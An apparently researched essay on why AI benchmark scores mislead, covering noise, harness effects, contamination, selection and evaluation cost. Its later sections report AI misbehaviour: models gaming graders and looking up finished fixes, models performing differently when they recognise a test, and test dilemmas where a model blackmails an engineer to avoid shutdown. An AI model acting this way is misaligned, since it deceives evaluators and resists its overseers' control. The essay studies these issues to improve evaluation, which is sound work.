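| IFEval | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 tries | 0.54 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of 10 tries | 0.29 |
| MATH | 0.25 |
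| MMLU | 0.22 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, used to be one of the noisy evaluations. Its score on a single run would probably have varied by about 0.9 points, and averaging ten runs should cut that to about a third. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a one-point gap between the scores two companies announce is noise.

These figures leave out the error that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test, which can be larger. AIME 2024 looks fairly stable at 0.54 points, but it has only 30 problems. If a model's chances of solving them were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of problems would add a standard error of 5.3 points, however many times the model tried each one.

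Whether that matters depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether a new checkpoint does better on these 30 problems can ignore it. Someone who says one model is better at competition maths is making a claim about problems outside the test, so they need to count both kinds of error.

### Signal and noise

Developers also want to know whether a result from a small, cheap model will hold for a large one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a property of benchmarks that would predict this. They define the signal of a benchmark as the spread of scores among comparable models, and its noise as the amount by which one model's score jumps around near the end of training. Both are relative to the average score:

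$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}} \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints}}{\text{their mean}}$$

Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with a billion parameters, the score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points, although the model hardly changed.

The main experiment used models trained on 25 different collections of text. For every pair of collections, Heineman and colleagues checked whether the scores of small models (60 to 750 million parameters) put the two in the same order as the scores of models with a billion parameters, and they called the share of matching pairs the decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. This makes sense because a benchmark can rank models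 reliably only if the spread between their scores is large compared with the fluctuation in each score.

Noise also limits how accurately small models can be used to predict a larger model's score. When the target was a model with 13 billion parameters, the predictions tended to be worse on benchmarks where that model's own score was unsteady (a correlation of 0.65 over 30 tasks).

To improve the ratio, the researchers then ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept only the best 16. Decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points, even though the test was much shorter. Adding tasks therefore does not always make a test more precise, because the new ones may be noisier than the old. But the 16 subjects cover less of general knowledge than the full 57, so the shorter test may suit a developer comparing training data but should not be used to report what a model knows.

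They suspected that the noisy subjects might be badly made. Earlier work had found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and ten of these were among the 20 noisiest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because we would expect about seven by chance.

Another remedy was to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. For the average of all 30 tasks, this raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%, a modest gain that required no extra training.

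The largest gains came from replacing right-or-wrong grading with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length. On GSM8K, the right-or-wrong scores of models with 150 million parameters predicted the order of the larger models only 46.0% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Bits per byte raised this to 76.7%. On MBPP, a programming test, it raised the figure from 68.3% to 95.3%, and 90% of the benchmarks improved. The Olmo 3 developers used a similar measure to choose their training text.

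The paper defines decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and the large models. The 76.7% therefore shows that small models' probabilities predict larger models' probabilities, but not that they predict which of the larger models will solve more problems.

### One success in several tries, or success every time

A programmer who asks an agent for five versions of a function may need only one that works. A customer who asks for a refund wants it to work the first time, and so does the next customer. Two measures reflect these different needs. The score called pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ do. On a task where each try succeeds with probability $p$,

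$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With a 75% chance per try, three tries give 98% for pass@k and 42% for pass^k.

These formulas hold only for a single task, so putting a benchmark's average score into them is a mistake. Two agents can have the same average and behave very differently.

| Agent | One try | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 75% chance on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
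| Always passes three-quarters of the tasks, never the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Evaluators therefore have to run each task several times and average over the tasks afterwards. Running exactly $k$ tries gives a very noisy result, so the usual method, as Lambert explains, is to run a larger number $n$, count the $c$ successes, and calculate how likely a random selection of $k$ tries would be to contain at least one of them:

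$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With three successes in ten tries, pass@2 is 53%. Using the 30% success rate in the simpler formula gives 51%, which is slightly too low.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one agent's score on the customer-service test τ-bench fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed at each task eight times in a row. If the agent had had a 60% chance on every task, its score would have fallen below 2%, so it must have been quite reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others. Knowing this is useful for a company deciding which customers to let the agent serve.

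*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around consistency. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, with each family made from one original prompt. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family. They all scored 100% on the matching measure of whether they could solve the tasks at all, so their errors came from inconsistency rather than inability. For the worst of the 18 models, the gap between these two measures was 80 points.

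Suppose a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, would pass only 61% of the families. The leading models did much better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. Tasks that involve looking at pictures produced 73% of all wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less on these tasks than on text tasks.

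*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra the highest consistency score, 92.4%. With only 136 families, such a score has a 95% interval of about 4.5 points either way, which makes the ranking at the top less certain.

The 86% presumably understates how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for easy questions that models get wrong. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries and reviewers thought a failure would look absurd.

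### How much of the score comes from the set-up?

More tasks and more tries reduce random error, but not errors that affect every task in the same way. The software around a model can cause very large errors of this kind.

GPT-6 Astra has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% with its own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). The 62.7% came from a run at maximum reasoning effort, according to *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (EconoTimes, 2026), so a higher effort setting does not explain the 37-point difference.

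Which score is right depends on what you want to know. Developers train their leading models inside their own harnesses, so Lambert thinks that testing them in a different one understates what they can do. The higher score is more useful to a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's software. But if every company uses its own harness, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better model. A common harness is fairer for comparing models, even if it suits some better than others. Constantin's title overstates the harness's role, since a harness can't solve the puzzles without a model.

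A bad result can also come from the software that runs the model. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, succeeded in fewer than 20% of its attempts to use tools when people ran it with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. vLLM's developers found and fixed three bugs, and the success rate rose to 99.9%. Anyone who tested the model before the fix would have badly underestimated its ability to use tools, even with a very small standard error.

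Time limits have a smaller effect that is easier to overlook. Terminal-Bench 2 stops an agent that takes too long, so an agent on slow hardware may fail a task it was about to finish. When evaluators allowed three to five times as long, GPT-5.2's score rose by 6 to 15 points, more than the gap between many competing models.

Evaluators have to make such choices even on a plain multiple-choice test. ARC Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI-3) was for years a standard test of scientific reasoning. Most evaluators showed the model the question without the answer options and computed the probability of each answer separately. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) points out that this makes some questions nearly unanswerable. If the model must pick the animal with the greatest mass, "puppy" is right when the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong when one of them is an elephant. Borchmann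 estimates that 31% of the questions require such a comparison.

Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 64% to 93% when the model could see all the options. On the easier half of the same test, the older GPT-NeoX-20B's score fell to the level of guessing when it had to choose among letters. So no format is best for every model, and a format that suited one generation can badly underrate the next.

Some developers changed formats without saying so. Meta reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent rise of more than 35 points. Borchmann ran both models in both formats to find out which format Meta had used for each.

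| Model | Meta's figure | Each answer separately | All options visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

The improvement was 7 to 12 points in either format, and the rest of the rise came from the change of format. Borchmann inferred the formats from the scores because the reports did not describe them, but the two formats give such different results that his inference is hard to doubt.

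### What precision costs

A few thousand more answers on an old multiple-choice test cost very little, but agents are expensive to evaluate because each attempt can take hundreds of steps. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 attempts, across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000. That is less than $2 per attempt, but it pays for only one run of each benchmark. Eight runs would cost about $320,000.

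Running each task eight times also improves precision less than using eight times as many tasks. In Miller's example, where a model's chances of solving each task are spread evenly between 0 and 1, eight tries per task reduce the standard error by about 35%. Eight times as many different tasks would reduce it by 65%, but somebody would have to write and check them. Repeats are still the only way to measure consistency, so evaluators who care about pass^k need them.

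The cost of a single run varies widely, and spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants, one run cost up to $2,829. On Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on websites, one combination of model and harness scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. With so few tasks, the two-point difference in scores is well within the noise, but the first run cost about nine times as much.

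Benchmarks that require an agent to train models cost even more. A run of MLE-Bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor and costs about $5,500. PaperBench costs about $9,500 per run with grading, so eight runs would cost more than $75,000. Lambert estimates that a thorough run of a modern set of agent tests costs over $100,000.

Developers pay again for every checkpoint they test. The research group EleutherAI released 2,464 checkpoints of its small Pythia models so that others could study how models learn. Running a standard set of tests on all of them could cost more than training them did.

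Researchers have found ways to run older tests with much less computing. HELM, a large collection of tests that Stanford published in 2022, cost about $100,000 to run on 30 models. Perlitz and colleagues later showed that 100 to 200 times less computing would have given nearly the same ranking. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated the full score to within about two points.

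A random selection of 100 questions would be less precise, with a standard error of four points at a score of 80%. The project used item response theory, a method from educational testing. This method uses many models' past answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The project then chose 100 informative questions and used a new model's answers to them to predict its answers to the rest. This works because thousands of the questions are nearly redundant, so a model that can answer one will almost always answer another. It works better for models of clearly different strength than for close rivals, and it depends on the same questions being hard for new models as for old ones.

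Agent tests have little redundancy to remove. They often have only a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, and each attempt is long and partly random, so one result is less useful for predicting the others. Scores also depend on the harness, so past results from one harness may not predict results in another. The best method so far keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed and drops those that nearly all of them passed or failed, because those tasks hardly help to tell agents apart. This makes a test 2 to 3.5 times cheaper to run and preserves the ranking of the agents. Nobody has found a general method of shortening benchmarks that involve training models.

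These prices limit who can check a company's claims. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost a university group more than $150,000. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has stopped adding new models for now so that its team can work on making the results more reliable.

Part of the expense is avoidable, because different groups keep paying for the same runs. A company, a university and an auditor may all test the same model on the same benchmark and each publish a single percentage. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has proposed a common format for sharing the result of every attempt. This would save money and let outsiders compare models task by task, which they can't do from published percentages. For the two coding agents, comparing task by task reduced the error from 2.5 points to 1.4 without any extra runs.

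## Why do evaluations lose their value once models are trained towards them?

Suppose the software company publishes its honesty test and other developers start to use it. Two years later, nearly every coding agent scores above 95%. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which of four causes raised them. The agents may have become more honest, so that the test is now too easy to tell them apart (saturation). Copies of the tasks may have entered the agents' training data (contamination). Developers may have tried many versions of each agent and kept the ones that scored highest (selection). Or the agents may have learned to satisfy the grader without reporting honestly (gaming).

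### Scores near the ceiling

As models improve, the tasks they still fail are increasingly the hardest ones and the faulty ones. Lambert sees every generation of benchmarks end this way. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, and 30 of them have a wrong answer key, so correct answers to those 30 always fail. A model that scores 60% fails 400 tasks, and the 30 faulty ones are 7.5% of its failures. A model that scores 96% fails only 40, and the same 30 are 75%. Anyone who tries to raise the second model's score will spend most of their time on the test's mistakes.

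Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best, divided it by the standard error of the gap to get $R$, and calculated

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index $S$ is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation. Saturation was high for 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

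The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results, they treated a test with $n$ tasks as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model scores 80% on a 500-task test and the fifth-best scores 75%. Their index is 0.85, which counts as high saturation, but with the ordinary standard error it would be 0.03. When they tried the ordinary formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so a test on which the top five models all score 20% can count as saturated. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

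Saturation can be good news. If the test was valid, it means that the best models can do the task.

### Tasks in the training data

Once a test is popular, people quote its questions in papers and forums and copy them into other datasets, so a later model may train on them without anyone intending it. Developers usually look for such copies by searching for shared wording. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, compared their training data with 208 benchmarks, looking for matching sequences of eight words or word-pieces, and removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks whose results it reports. No more than 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched. But the paper acknowledges that this search cannot find a question that someone has paraphrased or translated.

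Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for passages that set the same task as a test question in different words, or gave away the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. None of the filters they tried, which several developers have described, removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. In the reinforcement learning data they also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo developers had reported results on ZebraLogic, and have since fixed the problem.

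The MBPP result is less bad than it sounds, because the benchmark asks for short, basic functions, such as flattening a nested list, that any large collection of code will contain. A human programmer would have seen them in a textbook. An MBPP score is still reasonable evidence that a model can write common functions, but poor evidence that it can write unfamiliar ones.

To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The model's score rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half it had not trained on. They call this shallow generalisation, because the model got better at MuSR's kind of question but did not improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. The detective puzzles are a weak check, though, since the model scored close to chance on them from the start.

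The researchers also mixed in duplicates at their estimate of the natural rate, 4 in every 10,000 training examples (0.04%). Scores on the MuSR questions outside the training data still rose by 10 to 11 points. This rate is not far above the share of documents that the K2-Horizon developers removed, so rare contamination isn't necessarily harmless. But the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows that contamination at this rate can raise a score, but nobody knows how much of any published score is due to it.

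Contamination also speeds up saturation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are the most likely to appear in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer people copy them. Spiesberger and colleagues likewise found duplicates more often for the easier CodeForces problems. Once models have seen the easy questions, only the hard ones still help to compare them, which makes the test effectively much smaller.

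### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models on maths problems with reinforcement learning, but assigned the rewards at random instead of checking the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often did not improve the scores of other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

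Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues traced it to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change the probability of a word. The limit is proportional to the word's current probability. If it is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points in one update, while a word with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen often works through a maths problem by writing code that it cannot run, and it tends to do better when it does. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

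Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems word for word from a newer set. They then generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen cannot have trained on. Training with correct rewards improved Qwen's results on these problems, but training with random rewards gave no reliable gain.

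The completions are strong evidence that Qwen had trained on MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that this training caused the gains. Evaluating a long expression differs from solving a competition problem, and the habit of writing code may not help with both.

Both explanations may be partly right. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert, who worked on the experiments with Shao, suspects that Qwen trained on the same questions with different numbers. That could have taught it both the problems and the habit of writing code at once. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal activity and also concludes that random rewards activate memorised answers. It reports the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B.

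If *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is right, contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. The paper reports similar gains in some Llama models and in QwQ, another of Alibaba's models. According to its calculations, clipping is also too weak to provide a useful learning signal by itself.

Part of the measured gain may not be real. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base model did much worse when they put the questions in the official chat format, so a model that only got used to the format during training would seem to have improved at maths. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one when the untrained one is shown a few worked examples, which requires no training.

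None of these accounts explains every result, but under all of them a model's benchmark score can rise sharply without the model learning any mathematics from its rewards. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a 2026 conference recommends training with random rewards as a control and testing each method on several model families.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on tasks like those in an evaluation to fix a fault that the evaluation revealed. Anthropic did this after finding that its models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as an agent in a company and can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

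Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. They generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%, although the training cases closely resembled the tests. It fell to about 3% when the training answers also discussed the values behind the choice, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much of this data.

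However, training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations. The developers had mostly removed the misbehaviour that the evaluation could detect, without fixing the underlying problem.

Another set of training data worked better, although it looked much less like the test. It consisted of conversations in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the dilemma tests as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test had, and the model also did better in the audits. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

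These results come mainly from one model, and the audits were an older version of the ones Anthropic now uses. Still, they show that the same score can mean different things. The model trained on dilemmas and the model trained on advice scored about the same on the dilemma tests. But the score was a good guide to behaviour elsewhere only for the model trained on advice, because its training had not resembled the tests.

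### Keeping whatever scores highest

Even without seeing a test's tasks, a developer can spoil the test by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best, because the best score is partly luck.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. The site let some companies do this without publishing all the scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site's leaderboard, but their evidence includes data on two million comparisons.

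Suppose a developer runs the 500-task honesty test on 27 versions of an agent, all equally honest, and their average score is 80%. If any two versions disagree on 10% of the tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points. The part due to chance in each version's own score has a standard error of $1.4/\sqrt{2}$, or one point. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard errors above the mean. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version can therefore expect to announce a score of 82%, even though that version is no more honest than the others.

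Selection also favours anything that pleases the grader, whether or not it is part of the ability being tested. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training data from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Learning what the site's visitors ask and prefer is useful if other users are like them, but the leaderboard can't show whether they are.

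A developer who selects models by score may also discard the better one. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Contestants see a public score while the competition runs, but a private score on other data decides the result. The author's best entry on the private data scored 0.860 there but only 0.844 on the public data, where other entries of his scored up to 0.856. He would have discarded his best entry if he had selected by public score.

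### A benchmark made from failures

Test-writers can make a similar mistake when they keep only the tasks that a current model fails. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports, for instance, that Humanity's Last Exam used questions that every model tested had failed.

Suppose some test-writers run a model on a pool of 1,000 tasks. The model always solves 600 of them, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 half the time. In one run, it fails about 300 tasks, namely the 200 that it never solves and about 100 of those that it solves half the time. These 300 become the benchmark, and its makers announce that the model scores 0%. If they run the same model again, they should expect it to solve about 50 of the 100 uncertain tasks. Its score will then be

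$$\frac{50}{300} = 16.7\%$$

The model hasn't changed. The first score was too low because the makers chose the tasks on which it had been unlucky.

A different model of the same ability may appear to improve even more. The first model solved 70% of the pool. As shash42 points out, a new model that also solves 70%, but makes unrelated mistakes, would score 70% on the benchmark at launch. Real models tend to fail on the same tasks, so the effect is smaller, but people who see scores climb quickly from zero may still mistake part of it for progress.

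The test-writers could reduce this effect by running the model four times and keeping only the tasks it fails every time. About 12 or 13 of the uncertain tasks would remain, and the expected score on a fifth run would be 2.9%. With fewer runs, they could instead keep all 300 tasks, run the model once more and publish that score rather than the zero.

Neither remedy helps with faulty tasks, which a model fails on every attempt. If 30 of the original 1,000 tasks have a wrong answer key, they make up 3% of the pool but 10% of the benchmark, and a model that answers every task correctly can score no more than 90%.

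### Models that game the test

Reinforcement learning encourages gaming, because it reinforces any trick that the grader fails to detect.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that random mistakes by the grader do little harm. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Mistakes that the model can trigger at will do far more damage. In another experiment, a grader of arithmetic tasks passed any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When a similar trick worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it.

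Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks graded by scripts, in which exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Lambert reports that one open model searched a project's later history for the finished fix in 24% of its SWE-bench attempts. A model that cheats may therefore score higher than a better model that doesn't.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a score may reflect their behaviour in ordinary use less than how they "perform for the test" (*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

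### What the defences cost

Keeping a test private helps protect it from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes, and every developer who wants a score has to ask the people who hold the tasks. Wei thinks this inconvenience is a serious drawback, because researchers stop using tests that are inconvenient to run. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) also warns that even restricted tests can reach a model indirectly, for example when it learns from the output of another model that was exposed to them.

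Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they advise test-writers not to rely on secrecy alone. The evidence is weak because they compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. You would also expect the same result even if secrecy prevented all contamination, because secret tests become too easy when models genuinely improve.

Wei describes a compromise suggested by Christopher Manning, a language processing specialist at Stanford. A benchmark would have a public set that anyone can run and a private set that its makers use to check the results. If one model does much worse on the private set than on the public one, and other models don't, that model was probably trained on the public questions.

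The private set has to be fairly large for this to work. With 1,000 public and 250 private tasks, a model that scores about 80% on both will often show a gap of several points by chance, and only a gap of more than about 5.5 points would be statistically significant. The comparison can also miss the effects of training. In the MuSR experiment, training on reworded copies of half the questions raised the scores on both halves equally, so comparing the halves would not have revealed the problem. To reveal such gains, the private set would have to differ from the public one in more than its particular questions.

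Another defence is to keep writing new tasks. LiveBench, a benchmark of maths, programming and reasoning, gets new problems every month, so it is hard to include in training data. But people have to write and check those problems, and a score from March can't be compared with one from September unless the old models are tested on the new problems. Some benchmark creators have people look for questions that the latest models get wrong, then train new models on these questions and repeat the process. Computer scientist Moritz Hardt's research group proved that progress in such a cycle can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

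Rewriting old tasks takes less work than inventing new ones. Lambert mentions versions of maths benchmarks that keep the problems but change the numbers, to catch models that memorised the originals. These versions might not have caught Qwen, which kept its accuracy when researchers changed the numbers. Wu and colleagues used a program that can generate any number of arithmetic problems. These are much less likely to be contaminated, but they test only arithmetic.

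To guard against gaming, Lambert recommends removing everything the agent doesn't need from the test environment and checking its work in a separate environment. A second model can also monitor the first, but this is expensive. Removing tools also makes the work less realistic. Programmers normally have the project's history and the internet, so a test without them may understate the value to an employer of an agent that uses them well.

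### Why benchmarks worked anyway

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to lock their test data away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed over it for years. The field still made enormous progress. Hardt argues that if reusing a test did so much harm, machine learning should have gone wrong long ago.

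His explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't. The best evidence comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, was the main benchmark of the 2010s, and CIFAR-10, a much smaller one with tiny images, was used in more than 15,000 papers. When researchers rebuilt both test sets by the original methods, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Yet models that had done better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones. *ImageNot* (2024) went further, using a dataset made as unlike ImageNet as possible, with arbitrary, unrelated categories. The well-known ImageNet model designs, trained on it from scratch, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

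Competitions give similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The case of the contestant who nearly discarded his best entry is consistent with this, because his entries were within two points of one another and rankings are least reliable when scores are close.

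*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, by Mania, Miller, Hardt and colleagues, suggests that reuse did so little damage partly because many models are similar. In the example with 27 versions of an agent, if any two versions disagree on 2% of the tasks instead of 10%, picking the best one adds only about 0.9 points instead of two, because the scores of versions that make nearly the same mistakes differ less by luck.

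A reliable ranking is sufficient for choosing between two agents, but not for deciding whether either is good enough to use. A company that wants to know whether its agent gives false reports 1% or 15% of the time needs the score itself. According to Hardt's evidence, scores change even between similar datasets.

Even rankings are less reliable for language models. In the ImageNet and ImageNot comparisons, every model learned from the same training images. Language models train on different and mostly secret collections of text, so one may rank higher only because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. He proposes training every model briefly on the same examples of the task before testing it. This would make the comparison fairer, but evaluators would need permission and the means to train every model, and the results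 would apply to the specially trained models rather than the ones customers use.

Language models can do many tasks, so benchmarks often combine many results into one ranking, which creates another difficulty. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. Ranked by average place, A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, A falls to fourth place there, its average becomes 2, and B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt says that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive a combined ranking becomes to such irrelevant changes.

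Hardt's greatest worry is that models are becoming better than the people who evaluate them. Other models could do the judging, but they favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a small number of reliable human judgments. But when the new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of those human judgments would. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but thinks they can be fixed.

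## What separates a good evaluation from a popular benchmark?

Wei calls an evaluation successful if breakthrough papers use it and the community trusts it. His examples are GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE (tests of language understanding that predate today's large models), MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. Each became famous when an important paper reported success on it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, became known for its results on GSM8K, and OpenAI's programming model Codex for its results on HumanEval.

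Andrew Ng's standard, which Willison (2025) quotes, is that an evaluation should agree with a skilled human judge. A company's private test can meet this standard, though not Wei's, which requires other researchers to use the test. A famous test may fail Ng's standard for years before anyone checks.

### Seven mistakes

Wei thinks that it is easier to spoil an evaluation than to make a good one, and that most unsuccessful evaluations contain at least one of seven mistakes. He does not group the mistakes, but they differ in what they damage.

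| Mistake | Wei's example | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Scores that jump from checkpoint to checkpoint | Measurement |
| Many errors in the questions or key | Natural Questions | Measurement |
| Incorrect grading | Answers that the software fails to extract | Measurement |
| Too complicated | The first version of HELM | Adoption |
| Too much work to run | BIG-Bench | Adoption |
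| A task that means little | Recommending films, closing brackets | Both |
| Scores that reach the ceiling too soon | GLUE and SuperGLUE | Both |

Wei objects to nearly every mistake because it hurts adoption, even when the mistake also damages measurement. He objects to noisy tests because researchers find them painful to use, and to wrong answers because they make people stop trusting the test. This assumes that users will insist on accuracy, but they can only object to faults they notice, and they seldom look for faults that raise their own models' scores. A test that is too lenient can therefore keep its users longer than an equally inaccurate test that is too strict.

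The sorting is also a little too simple. A test that takes a lot of work to run gives less precise results in practice, because people run it once when they should run it several times.

### How a test wins users

To win users for a new evaluation, Wei usually offers to run it on other people's models, because they will like it and promote it if their model does well. He also recommends winning over managers, who can ask their staff to run it. When he made MGSM at Google, he worked with a colleague from another team, and the test gained some popularity there. But an evaluation's subject limits how many people will take an interest in it. He once made a benchmark of microscope images of diseased tissue, which got about 40 citations and no attention outside medical image analysis.

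Offering to run a test for others may make it popular, but it doesn't make the test more accurate. People whose models did badly have no reason to promote the test, so public enthusiasm comes mostly from those whose models scored highest. Developers also choose which results to publish. If two equally good models are compared on 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance, and each company can announce only the ten that favour its model.

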